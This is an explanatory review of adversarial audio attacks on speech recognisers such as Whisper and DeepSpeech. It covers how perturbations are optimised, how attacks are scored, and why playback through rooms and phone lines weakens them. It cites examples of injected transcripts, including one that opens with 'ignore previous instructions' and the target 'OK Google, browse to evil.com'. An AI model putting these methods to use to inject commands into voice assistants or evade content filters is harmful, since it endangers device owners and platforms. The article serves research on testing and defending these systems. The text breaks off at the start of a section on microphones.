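# Testing adversarial audio on the file and over the air, and why attacks on live transcription are hard to measure

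## Speech recognisers, adversarial audio and the ways it can reach a model

Adversarial audio is sound that someone has altered so that a speech model gets it wrong while a human listener hears more or less the original. The model is usually a speech recogniser, which turns sound into text for video captions, dictated messages and voice assistant commands. An altered recording might insert an instruction into the transcript or keep abusive speech out of it.

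*Producing adversarial audio*, a short online write-up, describes an attack on Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022 for anyone to download. In the original recording, a voice disclaims responsibility for any damage from excessive exposure to the sound, and Whisper transcribes the sentence correctly. Adding carefully computed noise to the recording makes the same model's transcript open with an order to ignore previous instructions. The noise is audible, but most people would probably still write down the original sentence, though the write-up reports no listening test. In this experiment, as in many published ones, the altered audio stayed on the computer and was never played through a loudspeaker or picked up by a microphone.

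### From sound to text

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a varying voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at regular intervals. Speech systems commonly use 16,000 of these measurements, called samples, per second. Each sample is a signed 16-bit integer (a whole number from −32,768 to 32,767), so ten seconds of speech is a list of 160,000 numbers. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which much later work builds on, treats a recording as such a list and alters it by changing the numbers.

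*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes Whisper, a speech recogniser that takes in 30 seconds of audio at a time, or 480,000 samples. A single sample carries almost no information about which vowel someone is pronouncing, so Whisper works on overlapping frames of 25 milliseconds (400 samples), each starting 10 milliseconds after the one before. A Fourier transform, which splits a sound into its component frequencies, gives the strength of each frequency in each frame. Side by side, the frames form a spectrogram, a grid with time along one edge and frequency along the other.

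Two adjustments bring the grid closer to human hearing. The software first groups the frequencies into bands on the mel scale, which are narrow for low sounds and wide for high ones. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on voice systems, gives a common formula for the scale, m = 2595 log₁₀(1 + f/700), where f is the frequency in hertz. By this formula, the step from 100 to 200 hertz spans about 133 mels and the step from 7,000 to 7,100 hertz only about 15. The software then takes the logarithm of the strengths, because people perceive loudness roughly logarithmically. For a 30-second segment, Whisper's neural network receives 3,000 frames with 80 bands each; later versions use 128 bands, according to *DiCoW* (2025), a paper that adapts Whisper to follow one chosen speaker. The conversion also discards phase, the point each frequency has reached in its cycle,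 so a change to the samples affects the transcript only if it changes the strengths in the grid.

The network has an encoder, which turns the spectrogram into a sequence of vectors, and a decoder, which produces the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the decoder computes a probability for every possible next token from the sound and the text it has produced so far, so an early mistake can affect the words after it.

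DeepSpeech, the system that Carlini and Wagner attacked, works differently. It computes a probability for each letter in each frame, 50 times a second. A final step then merges repeats and removes blanks, so that "a a b – – b" becomes "abb". Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note in their standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, that this design adapts more easily to streaming, where text has to appear while the speech is still arriving.

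### Perturbations and attackers

The attacker takes an original recording, x, and adds a second signal of the same length, δ, called the perturbation. The model receives the sum, x + δ. This sum is an adversarial example if the model makes an error on it while a human hears roughly x.

A targeted attack tries to produce one output that the attacker has chosen. Carlini and Wagner search for the quietest perturbation δ that, when added to the audio x, makes the transcript match the target phrase. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) attacked Whisper with the target "OK Google, browse to evil.com". An untargeted attack aims only to cause errors, which is much easier. Carlini and Wagner find such attacks on speech mostly uninteresting, because an attacker gains little if "test sentence" comes out as "test sentense". Untargeted attacks are somewhat more useful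 than this suggests, since someone who wants to get hateful speech past an automatic filter, one of the cases Olivier and Raj raise, only needs a sufficiently garbled transcript.

How an attacker finds δ depends on what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, they have its parameters and can calculate whether nudging each sample up or down would make the target text more probable. They nudge all the samples together, check the new transcript and repeat. Olivier and Raj allowed up to 2,000 rounds per recording, which took about 25 minutes on a medium-sized Whisper model. This is practical for a recorded file but far too slow for live speech.

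In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs, which are the transcript or sometimes the probabilities behind it. They can send many slightly different recordings and infer from the outputs which changes help, or they can build the perturbation on a model they do possess and hope that it transfers to the target. Abdullah and colleagues put attackers with partial knowledge in a separate grey-box class and add a no-box class for those who know nothing about the system, such as a caller whose conversations a surveillance program transcribes.

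### How experimenters score an attack

The usual measure of a transcript is its word error rate. A program lines up the transcript with a comparison text and counts the words that differ (substitutions), the extra words (insertions) and the missing ones (deletions):

word error rate = 100 × (substitutions + insertions + deletions) ÷ (words in the comparison text)

In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the correct transcript of a line from a phone conversation has 13 words. The recogniser made six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion, so the word error rate is 10 ÷ 13, or 76.9%.

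Ordinary speech recognition tests compare the output with what the speaker said. Research on attacks often needs a second comparison, with the text the attacker wanted. Suppose someone says "please call my sister tonight" and the attacker's target is "please open the front door". Both have five words. The table scores four possible outputs.

| Recogniser's output | Word error rate against the spoken words | Word error rate against the attacker's target | Exact match with the target |
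|---|---|---|---|
| please call my sister tonight | 0% | 80% | no |
| police all misty night | 100% | 100% | no |
| please open front door | 80% | 20% | no |
| please open the front door | 80% | 0% | yes |

The output "please open front door" has four errors in five words when scored against the spoken words, because three words differ and one is missing. Scored against the target, it has one error in five, the missing "the". A low score in the middle-left column means that the recogniser transcribed the speech accurately, while a low score in the next column means that the attack succeeded. A "word error rate of 20%" could therefore describe a failed attack or a nearly perfect one if the report doesn't specify which text was used for scoring. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021), a paper on defences, avoids this problem by scoring targeted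 attacks against both texts. The output "police all misty night" is a complete success for an untargeted attacker but useless to a targeted one.

Several features of the measure matter when comparing papers. Insertions count as errors, so the rate can pass 100%. Olivier and Raj report 115% for one attack on the smallest English-only Whisper model, whereas *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* caps every score at 100%. Differences in spelling and format also count, so "sentense" alone would give the two-word phrase above a rate of 50%. Radford and colleagues standardise both texts before scoring so that harmless differences in style don't count as errors. All words have equal weight, so losing "the" raises the rate as much as losing "not".

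Speech recognisers make errors even without an attacker, so an attack's effect should be measured against the normal error rate for that kind of audio. Jurafsky and Martin list normal rates from 2023–4 of 1.4% for clearly read audiobooks, 11% for meetings and 25.5% for dinner parties with distant microphones. An error rate of 30% after an attack would be an alarming increase for audiobooks but a small one for dinner parties.

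For targeted attacks, many experimenters prefer a stricter measure, the exact-match success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the transcript exactly matches the target. Carlini and Wagner count success this way. Under this measure, "please open front door" is a failure, even though a voice assistant might well act on it. Some papers also set a loudness limit. Olivier and Raj say they count only attacks whose perturbation is at least 30 decibels quieter than the speech, but their successful examples for the two largest Whisper models average 29.5 and 26.6 decibels quieter, so they can't have applied that limit throughout.

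Those decibels are a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the power of the original sound with the power of the perturbation:

signal-to-noise ratio = 10 × log₁₀(power of the original ÷ power of the perturbation)

At 20 decibels the speech has 100 times the power of the perturbation, and at 40 decibels it has 10,000 times the power. Power grows with the square of amplitude, so at 40 decibels the perturbation's samples are typically about a hundredth the size of the speech's. A higher ratio means a quieter perturbation, which is better for an attacker who wants to go unnoticed.

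Two papers can mean different things by a decibel figure. Carlini and Wagner report an average distortion of −31 decibels, which compares the largest sample of the perturbation with the largest sample of the original. If the speech peaks at 10,000, the perturbation peaks at about 280. This figure doesn't directly measure power, because a brief click and a hiss through the whole recording can have the same peak. *AS2T* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a study of attacks on systems that identify speakers, uses the power formula but puts background noise in the denominator, so a high ratio there means a quiet room. None of these figures measures what people notice. In *Producing adversarial audio*, the changes ended up mostly in the gaps between words, where there is no speech to mask them.

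### Three routes to a model

A direct-waveform test gives the altered file to the model as data. An everyday equivalent is uploading a video to a platform that screens new videos with a recogniser, where the uploader controls every sample in the file. This route adds almost no disruption, and Chen and colleagues treat it as adding none, but small changes to the audio can still be lost. The method in *Producing adversarial audio* had to rebuild its sound file every few rounds because rounding removed some of the perturbation. Abdullah and colleagues put MP3 compression, which many files undergo, in a separate class because it discards part of the signal.

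An over-the-line test sends the audio through a phone call or network connection without playing it through open air. For example, a caller might feed a prepared recording from a computer straight into a call while software at the other end transcribes it. According to Abdullah and colleagues, the audio can be affected on the way by static, compression, lost packets of data and jitter (packets arriving unevenly). Conventional phone lines also carry a narrower range of frequencies. Recordings in Switchboard, a widely used collection of phone conversations from the 1990s, have 8,000 samples a second, so they cannot contain frequencies above 4,000 hertz. A perturbation that relied on higher frequencies would be lost.

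In an over-the-air test, a loudspeaker plays the audio and a microphone picks it up before it reaches the model. For example, a video might play on a television near a phone with a voice assistant. Chen and colleagues write that background noise, reverberation (the overlapping echoes of a room) and the uneven response of loudspeakers and microphones to different frequencies all damage the audio. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, a study of systems that verify a speaker's identity, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out that this damage is hard for an attacker to resist because the perturbation has to be small to escape notice, and a small signal is easy to disturb.

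The names of the routes can mislead readers, because a name alone doesn't show whether the signal travelled down a phone line. Wang and colleagues and *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) both use "over-the-line" for a file that goes directly into the model, with no call involved. Abdullah and colleagues call this route "Over-Line" and the phone route "Over-Telephony-Network". *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) calls the file route "over-the-wire".

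The route matters because it changes the input the model receives. The direct-waveform test runs the model on x + δ. Wang and colleagues write the passage through loudspeaker, air and microphone as a function o, so the over-the-air test runs the model on o(x + δ). Carlini and Wagner's examples worked every time as files but stopped working after playback. Protopopov sees limited practical value in attacks that work only as files. Olivier and Raj, who have upload services in mind, consider the file route dangerous enough already. Research on that route continues, and the experiments in *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), a paper on attacking recognisers, all ran offline on public recordings and public models.

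Adversarial audio that works over the air may still fail as a file or on a call, so the routes may not fall into a simple order of difficulty. A perturbation fitted to the echoes of one room may depend on those echoes, and a phone line distorts sound differently from a room. It is therefore unclear how well success on one route predicts success on the others.

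## Tests that feed the file directly to the model

In a direct-waveform test, no room, microphone or phone line can interfere, so the perturbation almost certainly causes any change in the transcript. Many papers still follow a test design from 2018.

### The 2018 attack on DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech with full access to its parameters. They took the first 100 test clips from Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of recorded sentences, and chose ten wrong transcripts at random for each, which made 1,000 pairs of a recording and a target. They excluded only targets that were too long for the clip. DeepSpeech outputs at most one character per frame, which limits a two-second clip to 100 characters. An attempt succeeded only if the transcript matched the target exactly.

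A program can't search directly for the quietest perturbation that produces the target, because a transcript either matches or doesn't, and a bare "no" gives no hint about which samples to change. Carlini and Wagner instead used the quantity that guides DeepSpeech's own training:

loss(x + δ, t) = −log(probability of the phrase t, given the audio x + δ)

This probability adds up every way of spreading the letters of t over the frames, so the attacker doesn't have to decide when each letter should occur. The program then looks for the δ that minimises

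‖δ‖² + c × loss(x + δ, t)

while holding the peak of δ below a ceiling. The term ‖δ‖² keeps the perturbation small, the loss pulls the transcript towards the target, and c sets the balance between them. Whenever the program finds a solution, it lowers the ceiling and continues, for up to 5,000 rounds.

All 1,000 attempts succeeded, with an average distortion of −31 decibels, measured as the perturbation's peak relative to the speech's peak. The distortion varied widely, with a 95% interval from −15 decibels (about 18% of the speech's peak) to −45 decibels (about 0.6%). Carlini and Wagner report no listening test and invite readers to judge the samples themselves.

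Some targets needed louder perturbations than others. Each extra character added about 0.1 decibels, and filling a clip with the maximum of 50 characters a second raised the average perturbation to −18 decibels. Perturbing five-second clips of classical music could also produce chosen sentences, at −20 decibels and after 20,000 rounds. Silence was the easiest target, and a perturbation below −45 decibels could make DeepSpeech transcribe nothing.

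Carlini and Wagner state that they assume no playback noise. They report that their examples stop working after playback and "therefore present a limited real-world threat", though they expected later work to solve this problem, as had already happened with altered images.

Two further experiments show how fragile the examples were. Random noise too faint to change the transcript of ordinary speech was enough to remove the target phrase. To make an example that resisted noise at −30 decibels, about as loud as the average perturbation, the researchers used expectation over transformation, which optimises δ for its average effect over many random noises. This raised the distortion by about 10 decibels, making the perturbation roughly three times as large. Resisting MP3 compression raised it by about 15 decibels, or between five and six times the size. MP3 has no usable gradient, so they computed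 gradients as if compression left the signal unchanged, an approximation that was wrong in detail but good enough on average. They give no success rate or number of clips for either experiment, so these increases are rough estimates. Neither experiment included echoes, so an example played in a room could need a larger perturbation.

The perfect score was also specific to DeepSpeech. When Olivier and Raj ran the same kind of attack on Whisper, again requiring an exact match, it succeeded on 50% to 90% of sentences, depending on the model. In *Producing adversarial audio*, a 38-word target was still partly garbled after 750 rounds.

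### How many papers stop at the file

*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) reviews 86 studies of attacks on systems that check a speaker's identity. The current version covers publications up to March 2026. Kamel and colleagues write that most earlier work tests attacks only digitally, but they give no count, and they excluded papers that deal only with speech recognition. An older survey, *Adversarial attacks and defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (2022), lists only four studies with over-the-air experiments. The working distance was 0.3 metres in one and up to 3 metres in another.

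For speech recognition, the best available count comes from a table in the 2020 survey by Abdullah and colleagues. It lists 18 attacks, almost all of them on speech recognisers. Nine worked only as files, eight worked over the air, and one worked as a file and over the phone network. Six of the 18 use sounds that people hear as noise or cannot hear at all. Among the 12 whose audio sounds normal to a listener, eight stopped at the file and only three went over the air. (The survey's text adds a fourth, by Qin and colleagues, which the table marks as file only.)

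In a more recent comparison, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) mark three of nine earlier attacks as tested over the air. Their paper, *GhostPrefix*, presents an attack that plays a short sound just before someone speaks. They chose the nine to show what their own attack adds, so the share is not an estimate for the whole field. File-only papers still appear. *SoundBreak* (2026), on audio attacks against models that combine three kinds of input, lists the lack of physical tests among its limitations.

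### Do the reasons hold up?

Researchers have several reasons, some better than others, for feeding the file directly to the model. Results repeat exactly, the attacker can calculate gradients through the whole system, researchers can compare results across papers, thousands of trials take minutes, and the tests don't require a laboratory.

An advantage of these tests is that they can be repeated exactly. The same file, run on the same model with the same settings, should give the same transcript every time, and Carlini and Wagner published their code and audio for others to use. But the test has to use the same trained copy of the model. Abdullah and colleagues trained recognisers twice with the same design, data, settings and random seed, and found that attacks on one copy almost never worked on the other. They attribute this to tiny random differences in how graphics processors calculate.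 Because the result should be identical each time, a second run adds no information, whereas playing one clip aloud ten times can give ten different transcripts and show how reliable an attack is. Researchers can also share recordings of playback. *AdvSV* (2023) is a dataset of over-the-air attacks on systems that verify speakers, so others can test new models on the recordings without setting up a loudspeaker.

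The need for gradients explains how researchers compute an attack, but it doesn't explain where they test it. Nobody can calculate exactly how each sample will affect a transcript after a real loudspeaker and a real room. However, the calculation is over before the test begins. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, computed their altered speech entirely on a graphics processor, then played 100 clips through a loudspeaker and recorded them with smartphones. (Their attack adds no noise. It changes the features that a neural network extracts from the speech and rebuilds the voice from those.)

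Results are comparable within a paper but much less so between papers. Liao and colleagues ran six attacks on the same English recordings, against an unprotected Whisper model and against eight defences. One attack, from *Muting Whisper* (2024), puts a short sound in front of any recording to make Whisper output nothing. It produced a transcription error rate of 99.5% on the unprotected model but only about 6% on models trained to resist attacks, barely above the rate for unaltered speech. Repeating the comparison over the air would be tedious, because six attacks on 999 recordings make about 6,000 altered files, which would take almost 17 hours to play at ten seconds each.

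But the models, recordings, targets and loudness measures all differ between papers. Liao and colleagues could not find one loudness limit that made sense for all six attacks, so for each attack they used the strongest settings whose audio still passed three automatic quality scores. That is reasonable, but it is another convention specific to one paper. Kamel and colleagues complain that protocols made up for a single paper still dominate their field, and file tests have evidently not prevented that.

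Running a recogniser on files is fast, but making the attack can be slow. Carlini and Wagner needed about an hour of computing per example, or a few minutes each when they made ten at once, so 1,000 examples still meant days of work. The attack by Liao and colleagues takes about ten seconds per clip, or 2.8 hours for all 999. Examples built to survive playback can take far longer to make. Abdullah and colleagues list 18 hours for the one in Yakura and Sakuma's *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018).

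Liu and colleagues needed no laboratory for their playback tests, only an office, a laptop, two phones and a portable Bluetooth speaker. The main burden of playback is labour. They tested their digital attacks on the test recordings of LibriSpeech, a standard audiobook collection, but made only 60 to 100 indoor recordings per model and type of attack. *Hearing the Unspoken* adds that offline work has an ethical advantage, because using public recordings and public models involves no attack on a deployed system and no human subjects. That is a good reason to leave other people's devices alone, but a researcher can play altered audio to their own laptop without harming anyone.

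A better argument for file tests is that some questions have nothing to do with playback. Olivier and Raj tested whether Whisper's resistance to ordinary noise also protects it against deliberate attacks. Under random noise, Whisper did considerably better than a model of similar size trained on less data. Under untargeted attacks at a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, error rates across the Whisper models rose by 35 to 89 percentage points, and the Whisper model closest in size to the comparison model did about as badly. Playing the audio in a room would have added noise and echoes to both measurements and made the contrast harder to see.

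### What happens between the file and the transcript

Even in a file test, the audio passes through software that can change it. The experimenter first saves the altered sound. The recogniser's software then loads it, may change its sampling rate, pads it with silence, converts it into a spectrogram and searches for the most probable text. *Producing adversarial audio* shows how an experimenter can make mistakes at several of these steps.

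The method in that write-up changes the strengths in the spectrogram, then converts the spectrogram back into sound. Because the conversion can lose small changes, the program has to rebuild the audio repeatedly, and the attack may weaken each time before it recovers. An experimenter who scored the edited spectrogram without rebuilding the audio could report success for a sound that no file contains.

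Rounding samples to whole numbers when the experimenter saves the file can do similar damage in quiet recordings, though it hardly matters with loud speech. If a recording peaks at 500 and the perturbation is 45 decibels below that, the perturbation peaks at less than 3. Rounding can shift each sample by up to half a unit, which distorts a good part of the perturbation.

The version of Whisper in the write-up pads the audio with 30 seconds of silence before it computes the spectrogram. The optimiser could place part of the perturbation in that silence, which is not in the saved recording, so the program has to block changes there.

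The training loss can also mislead, so it can't replace reading the transcript. Besides words, Whisper outputs special markers for the language, the task and the timing. An optimiser can lower the loss by making these markers more probable without changing the words, so the write-up excludes them from the calculation.

Finally, the transcript also depends on how the software chooses text from the network's probabilities. Carlini and Wagner reduced the average distortion from −31 to −38 decibels by no longer strengthening letters that were already more probable than the alternatives. However, these quieter examples worked reliably only with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable letter in each frame. With beam search, which weighs many candidate alignments at once, the same audio and network often produced a transcript that was close to the target but didn't match it. A convincing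 file test therefore starts from the saved file, uses the recogniser's ordinary software and reports the decoder settings.

### Is an attack that needs a file a real threat?

Critics of file-only tests think that an attack should work through the air before anyone treats it as a serious threat. Kamel and colleagues want "physically honest" evaluation, with tests in rooms whose reverberation times range from about 200 to 800 milliseconds. They would regard a success rate that stays above 80% in those rooms as a genuine advance. By this standard, papers can describe their own attacks too generously. *Muting Whisper* calls its attack "truly practical", but Liu and colleagues mark it as untested over the air in their comparison.

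A great deal of audio reaches recognisers without being played over the air. Protopopov notes that many existing attacks are audio files meant for upload to a recogniser. Kamel and colleagues list internet calls, programming interfaces and compromised connections as other routes. An attacker using these routes can control the signal precisely and repeat the attack at scale, but risks leaving digital traces that a defender can examine.

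The reply is right about uploads. If a platform accepts uncompressed audio and transcribes it with a public model, the conditions are almost exactly those Carlini and Wagner tested. If the platform compresses the audio first, a perturbation that wasn't designed to survive compression may fail, and their MP3 experiment gives an idea of how much louder it must be to survive.

The reply goes too far when it includes calls, because a file test is weak evidence about call transcription. The audio in a call does not travel through air between the attacker's computer and the recogniser, but the line still distorts it. Abdullah and colleagues state that success as a file does not carry over to other routes. Only one of the 18 attacks in their table had worked over the phone network, and it could cause errors but not produce a chosen transcript.

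What the attacker knows about the model matters at least as much as whether the audio travels through air. In 2020, Abdullah and colleagues doubted that white-box attacks threatened assistants such as Alexa or Siri, because the companies keep their models secret and attacks rarely transferred from one model to another. This objection is somewhat weaker now. Liu and colleagues point out that many products build on a small set of reused models, and they attacked an open-source voice assistant and a note-taking tool that both use Whisper, whose parameters anyone can download.

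### Is success on the file an upper bound?

Nothing disturbs the signal in a direct-waveform test, but that alone does not make the result an upper bound on success over the air. If the result were an upper bound, these tests would be useful even to people who care only about playback. An attack that succeeded on 60% of files could succeed on at most 60% of playings, and a defence that stopped it on the file would also stop it in a room. Kamel and colleagues describe white-box results as an upper bound on effectiveness, but their reason is that the attacker knows everything about the model.

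This is plausible for targeted attacks, because noise and echoes change the audio in ways the attacker did not choose, and a random change is far more likely to spoil an exact phrase than to complete it. Two attacks on speaker recognition in the survey by Kamel and colleagues fit this pattern, with success falling from 98% to 50% and from 95.1% to 50% after playback. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the average success rate for forcing a whole transcript was 93.4% on files and 89.5% over the air.

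One of their models seems to break the rule, with 91.5% on files and 96.7% in an office, but the two figures describe different attacks because the researchers trained new sounds to withstand playback for the over-the-air tests. The office figure also rests on only 60 recordings, made with three attack sounds and two speech clips, so a gap of five points could easily be chance.

Even for targeted attacks, the bound is only a reasonable expectation. It applies to a single sound tested both ways, and it can fail for a perturbation fitted to the echoes of one room. Some attacks have no meaningful file version. DolphinAttack, which Abdullah and colleagues list as working only over the air, sends commands as ultrasound above 20,000 hertz, and the microphone shifts them down into the range of speech. A file with 16,000 samples a second cannot hold frequencies above 8,000 hertz, so testing the original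 signal directly would wrongly suggest that the attack is harmless.

For untargeted attacks, the bound fails for a simpler reason. The attacker wants errors, and playback causes errors on its own. Suppose a perturbation ruins 30% of the words when the model gets the file. In a noisy room it ruins only 15%, but the room alone makes the recogniser miss 25%. If the two kinds of damage are independent, 0.85 × 0.75, or about 64%, of the words survive both. The error rate after playback is therefore about 36%, higher than the 30% on the file, even though the perturbation itself ruins half as many words.

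Liao and colleagues report figures that look like a mild case of this. Measured against the words spoken, the word error rate for their altered speech was 75.4% when the model received the files directly and 78.2% after playback. For unaltered speech, the rate rose from 4.8% to 7.5%. Both increases were a little under three percentage points, as they might be if playback left the attack intact and added a few errors. However, the file test used 999 audiobook clips and the playback test used 100 sentences from three other speakers, so the different speakers and sentences could equally explain the rise.

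## What a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone do to a perturbation

When someone plays an adversarial file aloud, the loudspeaker, room, microphone and recording software all change the sound, so the recogniser receives a recording whose samples differ from those in the file. Chen and colleagues list equipment distortion, ambient noise and reverberation. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), which uses adversarial audio to keep recognisers from transcribing private speech, adds attenuation, the drop in sound level with distance. Timing also changes, though neither list includes it. After playback, the recogniser cuts the sound into frames at different points, and that alone can defeat an attack.

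### The loudspeaker

Playback turns the samples back into a voltage, which moves the loudspeaker's cone and pushes the air. A loudspeaker reproduces some frequencies more strongly than others, and this pattern is called its frequency response. Small speakers, for example, produce little deep bass because their cones can't move enough air.

Researchers who design attacks for playback usually approximate the frequency response with a band-pass filter, which removes everything below one frequency and above another, but they choose different limits. Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, kept 100 to 7,500 hertz, and Protopopov kept 50 to 8,000. Because devices vary, Liu and colleagues drew the lower limit at random between 1 and 1,000 hertz and the upper one between 4,000 and 8,000. A perturbation at 6,000 hertz passes both fixed filters, but about half of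 the random ones remove it.

The band-pass filters above only make existing frequencies stronger or weaker, so they don't reproduce the distortion from a loudspeaker near its limit. The speaker's cone can't follow the highest peaks of the signal and flattens them, which adds new frequencies. When it plays a 500-hertz tone, for example, it also produces faint tones at 1,000 and 1,500 hertz. In a small speaker at high volume, this distortion can reach 3% of the speech's amplitude, or 30 decibels below the speech. That is about the level of the average perturbation in Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech.

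### The room as a convolution

The microphone picks up the direct sound first, then closely spaced reflections from the floor, ceiling, walls and furniture. In *IMPERIO*, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) tested an attack in a laboratory with the loudspeaker and microphone about 3 metres apart, both 1.2 metres above the floor. Sound travels at roughly 343 metres per second, so at 16,000 samples per second the direct sound took about 138 samples to arrive. Based on this layout and the room dimensions given in the paper, the floor reflection arrived about 40 samples after the direct sound, and the ceiling reflection about 65 samples after it.

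If the loudspeaker played a very short click, the microphone would record a click for the direct sound, then weaker clicks for the early reflections, and finally a fading tail in which the reflections merge. This recording is the room impulse response, h. As Schönherr and colleagues note, it depends on the room's size, the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, the surfaces, the furniture and the people present, so an attacker can't predict it exactly.

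Every sample in an audio file acts like a small click and starts its own copy of h. The microphone records the sum of all the copies. For a played signal s, sample number n of the recording is

y(n) = h(0) × s(n) + h(1) × s(n − 1) + h(2) × s(n − 2) + …

This operation is a convolution, written y = h ∗ s. The frequency responses of the loudspeaker and the microphone are convolutions too, so one h can describe the equipment and the room together. With background noise v, the usual model of playback for a recording x with a perturbation δ is

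y = h ∗ (x + δ) + v

Experimenters rarely measure h with a click, because a click contains too little energy to stand out from the noise. *Attack on practical speaker verification system using universal adversarial perturbations* (2021) describes the common alternative, which is to play a tone that sweeps upwards through the frequencies and calculate h from the recording. Chen and colleagues point out that a response measured this way always includes the effects of the loudspeaker and the microphone. A response simulated from the shape of a room includes them only if someone adds them.

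### One reflection

A single reflection shows how a room alters a sound. Suppose it travels 3.43 metres further than the direct sound. It then arrives 10 milliseconds late, which is 160 samples. If it also arrives at half the amplitude, the recording is

y(n) = s(n) + 0.5 × s(n − 160)

One cycle of a 100-hertz tone lasts 10 milliseconds, so the echo arrives one cycle late and its peaks fall on the peaks of the direct sound. The amplitude rises to 1.5 times the original, or +3.5 decibels. At 50 hertz the echo is half a cycle late, its peaks fall on the troughs, and the amplitude drops to 0.5 times the original, or −6.0 decibels. The same cancellation occurs at 150 hertz, 250 hertz and so on, so the spectrum has a dip every 100 hertz.

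The dips shift in frequency when the phone moves. If the extra path grows by 34 centimetres, the delay rises from 10 to 11 milliseconds. The echo of a 500-hertz tone then arrives five and a half cycles late instead of five, and the tone's level changes from 3.5 decibels above what it would be without the echo to 6.0 decibels below. These figures are for steady tones. A recogniser averages neighbouring frequencies within its mel bands, which smooths out part of this variation, especially at high frequencies, where one band can cover several dips.

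A real room has thousands of reflections, and their duration is usually summarized by the reverberation time, T60, the time a sound takes to fade by 60 decibels. In a room with a T60 of 0.4 seconds, sound fades by 1.5 decibels in the 10 milliseconds between the start of one Whisper frame and the next, so the end of a loud vowel is still present in many later frames. If a perturbation in the following pause is 31 decibels quieter than the vowel, the vowel's tail takes about 0.2 seconds to fade to the perturbation's level, assuming the tail starts as loud as the vowel. Many pauses between words are shorter than that, which is a problem for attacks like the one in *Producing adversarial audio*, whose changes ended up mostly in those pauses.

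Schönherr and colleagues could adjust the reverberation in their laboratory, and their results fit this account. They played 20 adversarial examples five times each. When the reverberation time (T60) rose from 0.42 to 0.65 seconds, the word error rate against the attacker's target rose from 33.3% to 68.7%, even for examples they had computed with long simulated echoes.

### Why speech survives the room and the perturbation often does not

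It is tempting to think that a room filters out the perturbation and leaves the speech. The mathematics of convolution rules this out, because

h ∗ (x + δ) = h ∗ x + h ∗ δ

The room alters the speech and the perturbation in the same way. If it weakens the speech by 6 decibels at 150 hertz, it also weakens the perturbation by 6 decibels at that frequency. The recording still contains everything the attacker added, in an altered form.

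The attacker searched for a δ that produces the target text when added to x. Playback in the room changes both the speech and the perturbation, so the model receives h ∗ x plus h ∗ δ, a combination the attacker did not search for. The attack may still work, but there is no particular reason to expect it to.

Many attacks also leave little margin for change. Carlini and Wagner's search for the quietest perturbation ends with one that is barely strong enough to alter the transcript, so a small change in the signal can undo its effect.

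Speech is much more redundant than a perturbation. A vowel appears as several broad peaks in the spectrum that last for many frames, so a few narrow dips don't turn it into a different vowel. If a sound is still unclear, the recogniser can use the surrounding words. Whisper was also trained on 680,000 hours of audio, much of it recorded in ordinary rooms with ordinary microphones, and the correct transcript was the same whatever the echo. Nothing comparable in its training taught it to keep producing an attacker's phrase when the echo changes.

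If this explanation is right, larger and more speech-like changes should survive playback better. The attack by Liao and colleagues, which rebuilds the whole voice from altered features, did cause about as many errors after playback as on files.

The equation also assumes that one loudspeaker plays both signals. If someone speaks while a nearby loudspeaker plays only the perturbation, the two sounds take different paths, and the microphone records h₁ ∗ x + h₂ ∗ δ. Their relative strength then varies with frequency and with the positions of the person and the loudspeaker.

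### Background noise

Background noise, unlike the room itself, can drown out the perturbation while leaving the speech clear. Suppose speech reaches the microphone at 60 decibels, about the level of a conversation, in a room with 40 decibels of background noise. The speech is then 20 decibels above the noise. A perturbation 31 decibels below the speech arrives at 29 decibels, which is 11 decibels below the noise, or about a thirteenth of its power.

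The calculation is rough because Carlini and Wagner's figure of −31 decibels compares peaks, whereas the levels here describe average power. Noise from ventilation and traffic also lies mostly at low frequencies, so a perturbation at high frequencies can stand out even when the noise has more power overall. Background noise remains a problem even in a quieter room. Szurley and Kolter tested in an anechoic chamber, a room built to absorb reflections, and still measured 36 decibels of background noise on a scale adjusted to human hearing.

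Distance weakens the speech and the perturbation but not the noise. In open air, sound loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. Moving the microphone from one metre to four would lower the speech to 48 decibels and the perturbation to 17, which is 23 decibels below the noise. Indoors the loss is smaller because reflected sound also reaches the microphone.

Chen and colleagues measured in simulation how noise affects an attack meant to make a system misidentify which of a group of known speakers is talking. Any wrong answer counts as a success. They added noise at different levels to the altered voices. The results below are for their quietest perturbations, which they had not trained to resist noise.

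| Voice level relative to noise | Attack success, white noise | Attack success, background voices |
|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 69.7% | 99.8% |
| 10 dB | 7.5% | 90.9% |
| 0 dB | 1.3% | 73.4% |

White noise has equal power at all frequencies. In the last row it is as strong as the voice, yet the system identified the right speaker in almost 99% of cases, because the noise drowned out nearly all of the perturbation but left enough of the voice to recognise. Background voices weakened the attack much less, probably because they have little power at high frequencies and so leave part of the perturbation uncovered. Some of the attack's apparent successes with background voices may also have had another cause, since other people's voices can confuse a speaker recogniser on their own.

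Some attacks avoid the problem by using a louder sound. Liu and colleagues play theirs just before someone speaks, so speech doesn't have to mask it. They trained it with noise 20 to 25 decibels quieter than the attack sound, a far easier condition than one where the attack is 11 decibels quieter than the noise.

### The microphone and the recording software

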